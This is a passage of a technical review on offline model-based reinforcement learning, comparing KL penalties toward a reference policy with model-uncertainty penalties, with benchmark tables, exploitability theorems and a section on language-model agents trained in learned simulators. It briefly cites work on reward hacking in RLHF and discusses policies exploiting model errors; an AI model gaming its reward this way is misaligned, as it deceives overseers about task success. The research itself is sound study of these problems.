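These results offer little evidence about KL penalties, because Yu and colleagues did not run a KL-regularized method on these tasks. CQL is only a rough substitute, because its implicit penalty is much steeper for rare actions. Unlike CQL, a policy trained with a KL penalty inside a learned model could use the model's predictions. It might still have trouble with jumping, because a policy trained to run forward is a poor reference for it, but these experiments did not test that.

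### A behavior prior from another log

*Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models* used a KL penalty in a transfer experiment to help a policy move beyond the logged data used to train its model. Simulated Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah robots had to run backward on normal ground. One dataset contained forward running on normal ground, recorded from a policy at many stages of training. The other contained expert backward running on a slippery surface meant to resemble ice.

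The task required both datasets. The first showed how the robot moves on normal ground but not how to run backward, and the second showed backward running under different physics. MABE fitted its model to the first and its reference policy to the second. It then trained a policy in the model, with a KL penalty for departing from the reference.

The experiment compared this with three alternatives:

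- training for backward running in a model of the forward-running data, with no behavior prior
- training on the icy surface and using the resulting policy on normal ground
- starting from the backward-running policy and then training in the model of normal ground, without the continuing KL penalty

Only MABE learned the task. The last alternative failed even though it had access to both datasets and began with the right behavior. This suggests that the policy needed the KL penalty throughout training, as well as a good starting point.

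So the conservatism of a KL penalty depends on its reference policy as well as its weight. In the three-action example at τ = 1, using a reference policy from another source that chose a₂ 94.9% of the time, a₁ 5% and a₃ 0.1% would raise the learned policy's reward from 1.21 to 1.97.

The transfer experiment was favorable to this approach, because the second dataset contained expert examples of the desired movement, and backward running on ice resembles backward running on normal ground. MOPO's jumping task had no such examples. If the second dataset showed the wrong movement, the same penalty would presumably keep the policy close to that movement.

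### Methods that drop the penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learning needs deliberate pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, fits 100 models to the logged data and treats each as equally likely to be right. It looks for the policy with the best average return across these models, whereas a fully conservative method would look for the policy with the best return under the worst of them. The average can't be lower than the worst case, so NEUBAY's objective is less pessimistic, but it isn't a lower bound on the real return.

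The policy also has a memory of the episode so far, so it can try an uncertain action and stop if the result is bad. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two arms 100 times. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 in half of its pulls, and the models disagree about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always chooses the first arm. Without the penalty, it briefly tries the second arm and then keeps to whichever arm gives more reward.

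Suppose ten tries are enough to tell how often the second arm pays. If it pays 90% of the time, the agent earns about 90 instead of 50. If it pays only 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46. This advantage depends on getting more than one try. In the one-step example with three actions, an agent that maximized the average prediction would choose a₃ and earn 0.

Overestimated values become a bigger problem without a penalty, and NEUBAY counters them with long rollouts. The value target for a rollout of H steps is the sum of H discounted predicted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate is weighted by 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256.

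NEUBAY still measures ensemble disagreement, but uses it to decide when to end a rollout. A rollout continues until disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the logged data, and many lasted hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues instead ended rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

They grouped 33 datasets by the quality of the logged behavior and the range of states and actions covered:

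| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY did best on low-quality or reasonably varied data, while conservative methods did better on narrow data. The effect of adding an uncertainty penalty varied in a similar way. Strong penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets, but a suitable penalty raised the score on a narrow Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties didn't help on every narrow dataset, and they consistently hurt performance in the maze tasks.

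Adaptation after deployment explains only some of these results. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, NEUBAY averaged 75.8 without memory and 80.1 with it. On NeoRL, another set of locomotion tasks, the version without memory scored slightly higher, 66.8 to 64.7. Memory mattered much more in four maze tasks, where removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. *MOPO* relied on tests in the real environment, and so did Ni and colleagues, who used them to tune two settings for each dataset.

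PSPO is a more limited departure from conservatism, because its value estimates are less conservative but it still restricts the policy. It gives more weight to models whose predictions agree with the current value function, then samples from them to generate rollouts. Lin and colleagues call it pessimism-free, and its predicted returns were consistently higher than its real ones, so they were not lower bounds. But PSPO still has a KL penalty for departing from the behavior policy, and removing that penalty lowered the score on all 18 D4RL datasets, by 4.7% to 78.6%.

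*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also describes Bayesian reinforcement learning as pessimism-free, but its algorithm uses a regularizer based on Bregman divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. In this literature, "pessimism-free" often means only that a method doesn't deduct reward for uncertainty.

How much caution hurts a policy also depends on whether it keeps learning after deployment. The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that an offline policy that will keep learning should leave uncertain actions likely enough to be tried, because an action with almost no probability is hard to recover later. This argument applies only where trying such actions is acceptable.

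By this standard, the KL penalty does better in the three-action example. At τ = 1, its policy takes a₃ 1.7% of the time, so if a₃ were really worth 4, further learning could reveal it. The uncertainty-penalized policy always takes a₂, so it would gather no data on a₃ unless something else made it explore.

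## Which approach is more robust

Each approach is robust to a different problem. Behavior regularization uses no uncertainty estimate, so it can't fail because of a bad one, but it keeps the policy close to the logged behavior even when that behavior is poor. An uncertainty penalty doesn't tie the policy to the logged behavior, but it can fail when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. Benchmark results broadly fit this pattern, although tuning often affects results as much as the choice of method does.

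### When the models agree on a wrong prediction

According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and weak generalization. A particularly bad case is an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake. Suppose the disagreement on a₃ in the three-action example falls from 3 to 0.2, while its predicted reward stays at 4. At λ = 1, the penalized rewards are 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8, so the optimizer chooses a₃, even though its true reward is still 0.

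| Method | True reward, disagreement 3 | True reward, disagreement 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty, λ = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both, λ = 1 and τ = 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Both, λ = 1 and τ = 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.10 |

Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because no weight makes the optimizer choose a₂. Both the predicted reward and the disagreement are now twice as large for a₃ as for a₂, so a₃ has the higher score until λ reaches 20. At 20 all three scores are zero, and at higher weights the optimizer chooses a₁.

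With both penalties and τ = 0.7, the policy loses little when the uncertainty estimate fails, but it also gains little when the estimate is good, because the KL penalty still discourages the move from a₁ to a₂. Lowering τ to 0.25 allows that move, but then the policy depends on the uncertainty estimate to avoid a₃.

The KL penalty is instead vulnerable to large prediction errors. If the model predicted 8 for a₃, the KL policy at τ = 0.7 would take a₃ 94% of the time and earn 0.07. With a fixed τ, a large enough error always outweighs the penalty.

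A hard ceiling on the divergence prevents this. The original policy at τ = 0.7 has a divergence of 0.32 from π_b, and no policy within that distance can take a₃ more than about 9% of the time. Even if the model predicted an unlimited reward for a₃, the best policy under the ceiling would still earn about 1.00. This favors a ceiling where large prediction errors are likely, although Wu and colleagues found a modest advantage for fixed weights in their tests.

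Another defense is to train against the least favorable model in a set. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) does this, and its results got significantly worse when a randomly chosen model replaced the least favorable one. The paper's explanation is that random choices don't consistently expose the policy to bad outcomes. Ni and colleagues interpret uncertainty penalties as a softer form of planning for the least favorable plausible model.

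Both approaches need the set to include a model close to the real environment. If every model predicts about 4 for a₃, the worst prediction is also about 4. Even wide disagreement may not be enough. If the predictions for a₃ ranged from 2.5 to 5.5, a₃ would still look better than a₂ when judged by its worst prediction.

### Narrow data and poor data

The D4RL locomotion benchmark tests these methods on several kinds of data. It has three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and the comparison in COMBO's paper uses four types of dataset for each:

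- random data, from an untrained policy
- medium data, from a single partly trained policy
- medium-replay data, which contains everything recorded while training the medium policy
- medium-expert data, which combines medium data with data from an expert policy

Medium-replay data includes a lot of poor behavior but covers a much wider range of states and actions than data from one or two policies. The table gives averages over the three robots, calculated from the scores that Yu and colleagues list. Behavior cloning imitates the logged actions, and BRAC-v is the version of BRAC that includes the divergence penalty in the value target.

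| Data | Behavior cloning | BRAC-v | MOPO | MOReL | CQL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 17.7 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 52.8 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Medium-replay | 20.5 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 42.5 | 66.9 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 101.5 |

BRAC-v did better than MOPO on medium data and much worse on medium-replay data. The gaps were larger on some individual datasets. BRAC-v scored 81.1 to MOPO's 17.8 on Walker2d medium, and 0.6 to MOPO's 67.5 on Hopper medium-replay.

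These results fit the expectation that staying near the log helps with narrow data and hurts with poor but varied data. But staying too close to the log can't explain all of BRAC-v's failures. On Hopper medium-expert it scored 0.8, while behavior cloning scored 111.9. A policy that stayed close to that log should have done far better, so probably the penalty was too weak, the estimate of π_b was poor, or training was unstable.

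MOPO and BRAC also differ in more than their penalties, because BRAC is model-free. MOPO's advantage on medium-replay data could come from its learned model. A fair test would have to compare the two penalties using the same model.

COMBO did well on every type of data except random. Yu and colleagues claim that it has the best result in 9 of the 12 settings, but in one of these, Hopper medium-expert, behavior cloning scored slightly higher (111.9 to 111.1). On Walker2d medium, COMBO leads BRAC-v by only 0.8 points, well within COMBO's confidence interval of ±2.8. MOReL has the highest score in the other three settings, two of which use random data.

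A door-opening test with camera images gives a more extreme example of narrow data. Yu and colleagues trained a robot arm with COMBO and with LOMPO, a method that penalizes model uncertainty in image-based tasks. Both succeeded every time when the log mixed expert and partly trained behavior. With expert data alone, COMBO succeeded 96.7% of the time and LOMPO never did. One possible reason is that an expert log contains few examples of bad actions and their results for the model to learn from. The result may also reflect LOMPO's uncertainty measure, the variance of the models' log-likelihoods, which tracked errors poorly in the comparison described earlier.

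Narrow data remained difficult for MOPO after tuning. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested its tuned version on pen and hammer tasks for a simulated robot hand. The data included human demonstrations, and the rewards were sparse. CQL, which stays close to the logged actions without using a model, scored higher on five of the six datasets. On expert data, CQL scored 107.0 on the pen task and 86.7 on the hammer task, while MOPO scored 50.6 and 23.3. The paper suggests that the model may have predicted the sparse rewards badly, so the uncertainty penalty may not be the main cause of MOPO's lower scores.

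### Copied scores and different settings

Most papers in this literature copy scores for older methods instead of running those methods again. Yu and colleagues took the MOPO, MOReL and CQL scores from those methods' own papers and the BRAC and behavior cloning scores from the D4RL paper. The copies don't always agree:

| Method and dataset | Score in one table | Score in another |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, Hopper medium-replay | 67.5 (Yu and colleagues) | 92.5 (Villaflor and colleagues) |
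| CQL, Hopper medium | 86.6 (Yu and colleagues) | 58.0 (*Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models*) |
| COMBO, Hopper medium-replay | 89.5 (Yu and colleagues) | 73.1 (*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) |

Reported scores for the same method on the same dataset sometimes differ by 16 to 29 points, which is more than many of the differences between methods. Some of these discrepancies probably come from successive versions of the same paper.

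Methods of the same type can also differ widely. MOReL and MOPO both penalize model uncertainty, but MOReL averages 72.9 and MOPO 42.1 in the table in *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models*, which covers nine datasets and leaves out random data. That gap is more than four times the gap between MOPO and BRAC-v, which averages 35.5. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, MOReL's scores come from a later version of D4RL with better-performing data, so the gap doesn't reflect the algorithms alone.

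Tuning also changes the Walker2d medium result, where behavior regularization seemed to have its clearest advantage. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reran MOPO with its original settings and got −0.1, lower than the published 17.8. Tuning raised the score to 79.7, close to BRAC-v's 81.1. The tuned version used a different uncertainty measure, a penalty weight of 5.28 and rollouts of 14 steps.

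This shows what an uncertainty penalty can achieve with good settings, but not that someone with only a log could find them. A robust method should also perform acceptably when its weight is wrong. In the three-action example with the original disagreement, a wide range of λ earns the full reward of 2, but any λ below that range earns 0. A KL penalty never earns the full reward, but it earns at least as much as copying the log whenever τ is above about 0.47.

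Setting τ far too high returns the policy to the logged behavior, whose performance is known, while setting λ far too high moves it towards the behavior with the lowest model uncertainty, whether or not that behavior is useful. The four-legged robot described earlier, for example, often stood still when λ was too high. If the log shows acceptable behavior, it is therefore safer to set τ too high than λ.

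### Removing one component at a time

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an ablation of MABE in *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models*. The version tested combines a KL penalty towards MABE's behavior prior with an uncertainty penalty. The paper removed one component at a time, keeping the others fixed, and tested on the nine D4RL datasets.

| Component removed | Average fall in performance | Datasets with a fall |
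|---|---|---|
| Behavior prior | 41% | 8 of 9 |
| Training in the learned model | 48% | 7 of 9 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 9% | 2 of 9 |

The version without the uncertainty penalty still had a KL penalty to keep it close to good logged behavior, while the version without the behavior prior was essentially MOPO. In this setup, the KL penalty contributed much more than the uncertainty penalty. Both versions trained in a learned model, so comparing them avoids the main problem with comparing MOPO and BRAC.

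This evidence is still limited because the researchers were testing their own algorithm and the main results use only three training runs per dataset. The behavior prior also favors logged actions with high estimated value, so the 41% includes the benefit of both improving the prior and staying close to the data.

The result also depends on how well the uncertainty penalty was tuned. On the same nine datasets, MABE averages 77.5, and the tuned version of MOPO in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* averages 79.6 without a behavior prior. The two papers used different code, and the tuned version had separate settings for each dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that MOPO is better. But it suggests that an uncertainty penalty alone can work well on these tasks, and that the behavior prior might have mattered less if the ablation had used a better-tuned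 penalty.

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept MOPO's settings for training the model and generating rollouts, but trained the policy with ReBRAC, a later behavior-regularized method. The combination, MoBRAC, outperformed the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Because ReBRAC differs from the algorithms it replaced in more than its regularization, this result is weaker evidence about the penalty than an ablation would be. The paper attributes the poor results of earlier model-based methods outside locomotion partly to overfitted hyperparameters.

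### Using both penalties

MB2PO, the algorithm from Villaflor and colleagues that uses both penalties, first trains a policy with AWAC for 500,000 updates on the logged data alone. It then continues training on a mixture of logged steps and rollouts with penalized rewards.

The combined method beat MOPO on 8 of the 12 datasets where both had scores. The averages below, again over three robots, come from Villaflor and colleagues' results.

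| Data | AWAC alone | MOPO | AWAC, then MB2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| Medium | 50.1 | 26.9 | 58.9 |
| Medium-replay | 29.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Medium-expert | 87.2 | 54.9 | 90.0 |

The combined method, MB2PO, roughly matched or beat the better single method on three of the four dataset types. MOPO won on four datasets, the three random ones and Hopper medium-replay. The wins on random data fit a drawback of behavior regularization, since a KL penalty towards a random policy discourages the changes that would improve it. When further training in the model reduced AWAC's score, the drop was less than 3 points. On three expert-only datasets, for which MOPO had no published scores, MB2PO stayed close to expert performance.

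Villaflor and colleagues argue that the KL constraint helps because the model is likely to be accurate near the logged data, even where the uncertainty estimates are poor. But they drew 80% of each training batch from the log for most datasets and only 1% for the medium-replay datasets, which changes the meaning of the KL penalty.

If ω is the proportion of logged data, training approximately maximizes

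E[Q(s,a)] − τ · [ω · D_KL(π ‖ π_b) + (1 − ω) · D_KL(π ‖ π_recent)]

where π_recent represents the policy's own recent versions. With ω = 0.01, almost all of the penalty is for changing too quickly, and hardly any is for leaving the log.

Over many rounds, the recent policies can themselves move away from the log. Suppose that Q stays fixed, π_recent is just the previous policy, and each round solves the problem exactly. The solution for the next policy is then proportional to

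π_b(a)^ω · π_recent(a)^(1−ω) · exp(Q(a)/τ)

The policy stops changing between rounds when it is proportional to π_b(a) · exp(Q(a)/(τω)), which is the ordinary KL solution with weight τω. At τ = 1, this long-run weight is 0.8 if 80% of the data comes from the log but only 0.01 if 1% does. In the three-action example without an uncertainty penalty, four rounds at ω = 0.01 reduce the reward from 1.10 to about 0.08.

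MB2PO's updates are much smaller than this calculation assumes, and it averages over the last 100 versions of the policy. Still, the KL penalty alone would offer little protection against long optimization at this setting. MB2PO's good results on medium-replay data probably depended more on its uncertainty penalty, short rollouts and limited training.

Villaflor and colleagues kept rollouts short, using one step for most datasets and five for several HalfCheetah datasets, because longer rollouts tended to make the Q-values explode. They set the penalty weight λ to 1 throughout. The tuned version of MOPO used much longer rollouts, often with a larger penalty weight, so a combined method might also tolerate long rollouts if λ were higher. Villaflor and colleagues also chose the better of two settings for each dataset, which makes their results somewhat optimistic.

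A method can vary the KL weight by action instead of using one weight everywhere. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) regularizes more strongly when the policy's action looks unfamiliar and less strongly when the log covers it. It judges familiarity by Morse scores, a learned measure of closeness to the logged data. In the three-action example, this could allow the move to a₂ while still discouraging a₃. The protection would remain even if the models agreed, because the score doesn't depend on their predictions. But the method would fail if it scored a₃ as familiar.

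### Whether closeness can rule out exploitation

The benchmarks can't show whether a strict enough limit on the policy would prevent exploitation altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this formally. It calls two transition models, T and T′, exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the models rank in opposite orders:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

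Here J is the expected return, T can be the real environment, and T′ can be the learned model. The reward function is the same in both. The three-action example fits this definition if each action leads to a state with a known reward and the model predicts the wrong state after a₃.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning one in which any policy's action probabilities can change slightly in every direction without the policy leaving the subset. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

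The proof compares how the two returns respond to a small change in the policy. If some change increases the return in one model and reduces it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the open subset, the two returns increase in the same directions throughout it. With finitely many states and actions, each return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so agreement on even a small open subset extends to all policies, and the two models must rank them identically.

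Limiting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because these sets also contain open subsets. For a finite set of policies, however, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there may be no pair of models that rank the policies differently without being exploitable. Its counterexample has three policies. Under any transition model, one earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third is always in between. Exploitation is impossible in this case because every model ranks the three policies correctly.

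The theorem applies to KL constraints. If π_b gives every action some probability in every state, then any KL limit above zero permits all policies sufficiently similar to π_b, so the permitted set contains an open subset. An imperfect model can therefore still rank some permitted policies in the wrong order, however strict the limit is.

The argument needs adjusting if π_b never takes some actions. A policy within the KL limit can't take them either, so the permitted set no longer contains an open subset of the full policy space. If we remove those actions, the same argument should apply to the remaining ones, provided the models still rank the remaining policies differently.

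A small change to π_b in the three-action example produces a reversed pair. Moving one percentage point of probability from a₂ to a₃ raises the predicted reward from 1.102 to 1.122 but lowers the true reward from 1.098 to 1.078. The new policy's divergence from π_b is only 0.017, and a smaller move would give a smaller reversal.

A KL limit still restricts the damage. The table shows the lowest true reward that any policy within each limit can earn, whatever the model predicts. Copying the log earns 1.10.

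| Limit on KL divergence from π_b | Lowest possible true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 6.91 | 0 |

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will end with a worse policy. The KL policy at τ = 1 has a divergence of 0.10 and earns 1.21, more than the logged behavior earns, even though reversed pairs exist within the same distance. Staying close to the logged behavior therefore limits the harm from exploitation but doesn't rule exploitation out, and the limit is looser over many steps.

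### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Because tiny reversals may not matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a weaker property. Two models are ε-exploitable if they reverse the order of two policies and both differences in return are larger than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H(ε,δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

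where δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions at any state and action. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, so the condition holds. If the learned model then predicts that a policy will beat π_b by more than 1, the policy's real return can't be more than 1 below that of π_b. The highest possible return is 10.

The guarantee weakens quickly over longer horizons. At γ = 0.99 and the same model error, both differences in a reversed pair can be almost 50 when the highest possible return is 100. The paper proves the bound is tight by constructing an environment that reaches it, though most environments may be less sensitive.

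An offline learner usually can't verify δ, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those missing from the log. If the model is completely wrong about one of them, δ can be 1, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. A KL penalty makes such actions rare but leaves them in the maximum. A support constraint can remove them, which should give a longer safe horizon if the remaining policies also stay in states where the model is accurate. MOReL's threshold can have a similar effect by ending rollouts where the models' predictions differ, but if the models all made the same wrong prediction for a₃, the threshold would leave that action available.

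## What a reference policy does for a language-model agent

The methods described so far measure distance from the policy that produced the log. Language-model training usually measures distance from the initial model, called the reference policy π_ref. The penalty has the same form, but unless π_ref resembles the policy that generated a learned simulator's training data, the penalty does not keep an agent in situations where the simulator is accurate.

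### How the KL term enters training

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is all the text so far, including any results returned by tools, and the action is the next token. Training starts with two copies of the same model. One copy, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π, generates replies and receives a reward for each, and training updates it to make high-reward replies more likely.

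Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract the penalty from the reward. For a prompt x and a reply y, the modified reward is

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − τ · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Papers on language models usually write β for τ. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over replies from π. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum with one term per token. If π gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and π_ref gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the terms are 0.22, 0 and 0.41. They add up to 0.63 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At τ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.063, which would reduce a reward of 1 to 0.94.

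When the KL term is part of the reward, training typically subtracts each token's term from that token's reward and adds the task reward at the end of the reply. The return for an early token then includes the deductions for later ones, as it does when BRAC puts its penalty in the value target. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead subtracts τ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the training objective of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to one prompt and compares their rewards. As usually implemented, the penalty for a token then ignores divergence at later tokens, as it does when BRAC applies its penalty only in the policy update. Some implementations also average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, so the penalty for one changed token is a tenth as large in a reply ten times as long.

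The optimal policy follows the exponential formula given earlier, with π_ref in place of π_b. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Replies with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they have under π_ref because, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out, moving probability between them does not increase the expected reward. Without the KL term, a policy that always writes the same top-scoring reply is also optimal.

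### KL control in dialog

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed log of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 dialog models. The reward came from signs of enjoyment in the user's replies, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer messages, plus a bonus for asking questions. At each token, their KL term adds log π_ref, which favors words likely under a pretrained model, and −log π, which favors variety.

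Without the KL term, a chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, often in sentences that made no sense. Users rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The versions with KL control totaled 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, and the others totaled 10.6 to 11.9. Chatbots trained with KL control drew more positive responses from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. The penalty clearly prevented harm, but the evidence that training improved the conversations is weaker.

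Jaques and colleagues also tried a reference that averaged several dialog models, optionally weighted by each model's share of the log. This brings π_ref closer to π_b but doesn't make them equal. Suppose half the log comes from a model that always writes "good morning" and half from one that always writes "hello there". After "hello", the log always continues with "there". An average with fixed weights still gives half its probability to whatever the first model would write after "hello", even though that model never writes "hello" itself.

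### Exact probabilities

Classical offline algorithms usually have only an estimate of π_b. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied policies fitted to demonstrations of robot control. These policies predicted a normal distribution over actions, and its spread shrank towards zero in unfamiliar states.

The effect on the penalty can be very large. Suppose the learned policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its average action differs from the reference's by 0.5. The KL divergence is 1.6 if the reference has a standard deviation of 0.5, but 51 if that standard deviation falls to 0.05, even though the reference's average action may be a bad guess in that state. Rudner and colleagues obtained better results with a Gaussian process, whose predicted spread increases with distance from the data.

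One pass through the fixed copy of a language model gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Standard models give each token a positive probability, so the log ratio is finite. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* that a pretrained model also describes plausible language better than a model fitted to a small log could. Their log had 45,179 exchanges after filtering, and the vocabulary had 20,000 tokens.

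Exact probabilities remove the error in estimating the reference policy, but the reference may still be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations and may differ from the behavior policy.

### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized to a base model. In July 2025, *Scaling Up RL* cited four recent works that favored removing the KL term, on the grounds that models naturally diverge from their starting point when they train on long reasoning.

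Results on mathematics suggest that removing the KL penalty can be harmless. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO without the penalty raised a small model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%, and the paper reports little difference when the penalty was included. *APO* (2025) found that in longer training of a model that also handles images, the version without the penalty learned faster at first, but its reasoning later got worse, while the version with the penalty kept improving. The penalized version was also consistently better on general benchmarks.

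Other methods keep the penalty but change the reference. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the KL term for stability and variety, but reports that it can dominate the loss and stall learning. The method therefore resets the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, to prevent any single large policy change while training rewards shorter reasoning.

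*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses a weight of τ/i in round i. If every round converges, the two methods have the same optimal policy, for the same reason as in Hu and colleagues' method. In practice, the schedule beat a fixed weight but did not match resets. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

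Resetting the reference policy limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model. That may be enough for mathematics with checkable answers, where a checker is as reliable on unusual solutions as on familiar ones. A learned simulator may be less reliable on unusual behavior, so the success of these recipes on mathematics is weak evidence that they would work for training an agent inside a simulator.

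### Whether the reference keeps the simulator accurate

A simulator for a language-model agent takes the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, such as a tool call, and predicts what the environment would return. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains such simulators on more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. The data include runs by automated agents, public recordings of terminal sessions and tool use, and trajectories from the team's own model development. The behavior policy is therefore a mixture of many agents and people. The agents that later train in the simulator start from separate Qwen models.

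*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes a recurring failure called hallucination drift. As an agent explores states on which the simulator never trained, the simulated responses diverge from those of any real environment. A KL penalty seems to offer protection, since it keeps the agent near familiar behavior. But the behavior is familiar to the reference, while the simulator's accuracy depends on the log. The two distances are related by

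D_KL(π ‖ π_b) = D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + E_π[log(π_ref / π_b)]

This follows from writing π/π_b as (π/π_ref) · (π_ref/π_b), taking logarithms and averaging over π's actions. It also holds for complete interactions, because the environment's probabilities cancel.

The KL penalty limits only the first term on the right. The last term has no upper limit, and it is infinite if π and π_ref both sometimes take an action that π_b never takes. This can happen even before training, when π equals π_ref and the first term is zero, because the agent may already use tools in ways that the log doesn't contain.

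The last term can also be negative. Suppose a search tool call makes up half of the logged actions in some state, and the reference policy makes that call 5% of the time. A policy that always makes the call is 3.0 nats from the reference but only 0.69 nats from the logged behavior, so the penalty discourages an action that the log covers well.

Some simulators have no task log to stay close to. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a general reasoning model as the simulator and gives it tool descriptions and an example trajectory, but no data from the test environment. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, agents trained this way did better on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. The simulator's broader training can evidently make it useful outside any particular log, although neither KL distance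 shows where it will fail.

### A chat model or a model of the log

Changing the reference policy can reverse which actions the penalty favors. In this invented example, a customer-service agent has three tools, and the simulator was trained on data with very few refunds.

| Action | Log (π_b) | Reference fine-tuned on the log | General chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
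| Offer store credit | 0.299 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Issue a refund | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Before any reinforcement learning, an agent that starts from the fine-tuned reference is 0.014 nats from the log, while one that starts from the chat model is 2.12 nats away. The next table gives the KL divergence of two possible trained policies from each distribution.

| Policy | From the log | From the fine-tuned reference | From the chat model |
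|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers credit | 1.21 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Always issues a refund | 6.91 | 4.61 | 0.92 |

With the chat model as the reference, the penalty for always issuing refunds is less than half the penalty for always offering credit, even though the simulator has far more data on credit. With the fine-tuned reference, the penalty for refunds is nearly four times as large. If the KL term is meant to protect against simulator errors, a reference trained on the actions in the simulator's logs is therefore the better choice.

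Fine-tuning the reference policy on the log still doesn't guarantee that a policy close to it is also close to the log. Fine-tuning reduces D_KL(π_b ‖ π_ref), which averages over logged actions, while the identity requires an average over the new policy's actions. If the log contained no refunds and the fine-tuned model gave them a probability of 1%, D_KL(π_b ‖ π_ref) would be only 0.01, but any policy that ever issued a refund would be infinitely far from the log. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that two policies can both be arbitrarily close to a base model and infinitely far from each other.

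They also argue that a good imitator must assign some probability to behavior it has never seen. Their theorem is about an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts actions that get high reward. The data can't distinguish the two before the event. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ times the original's. A policy that follows the variant after the event then incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats from that point on, however long it runs.

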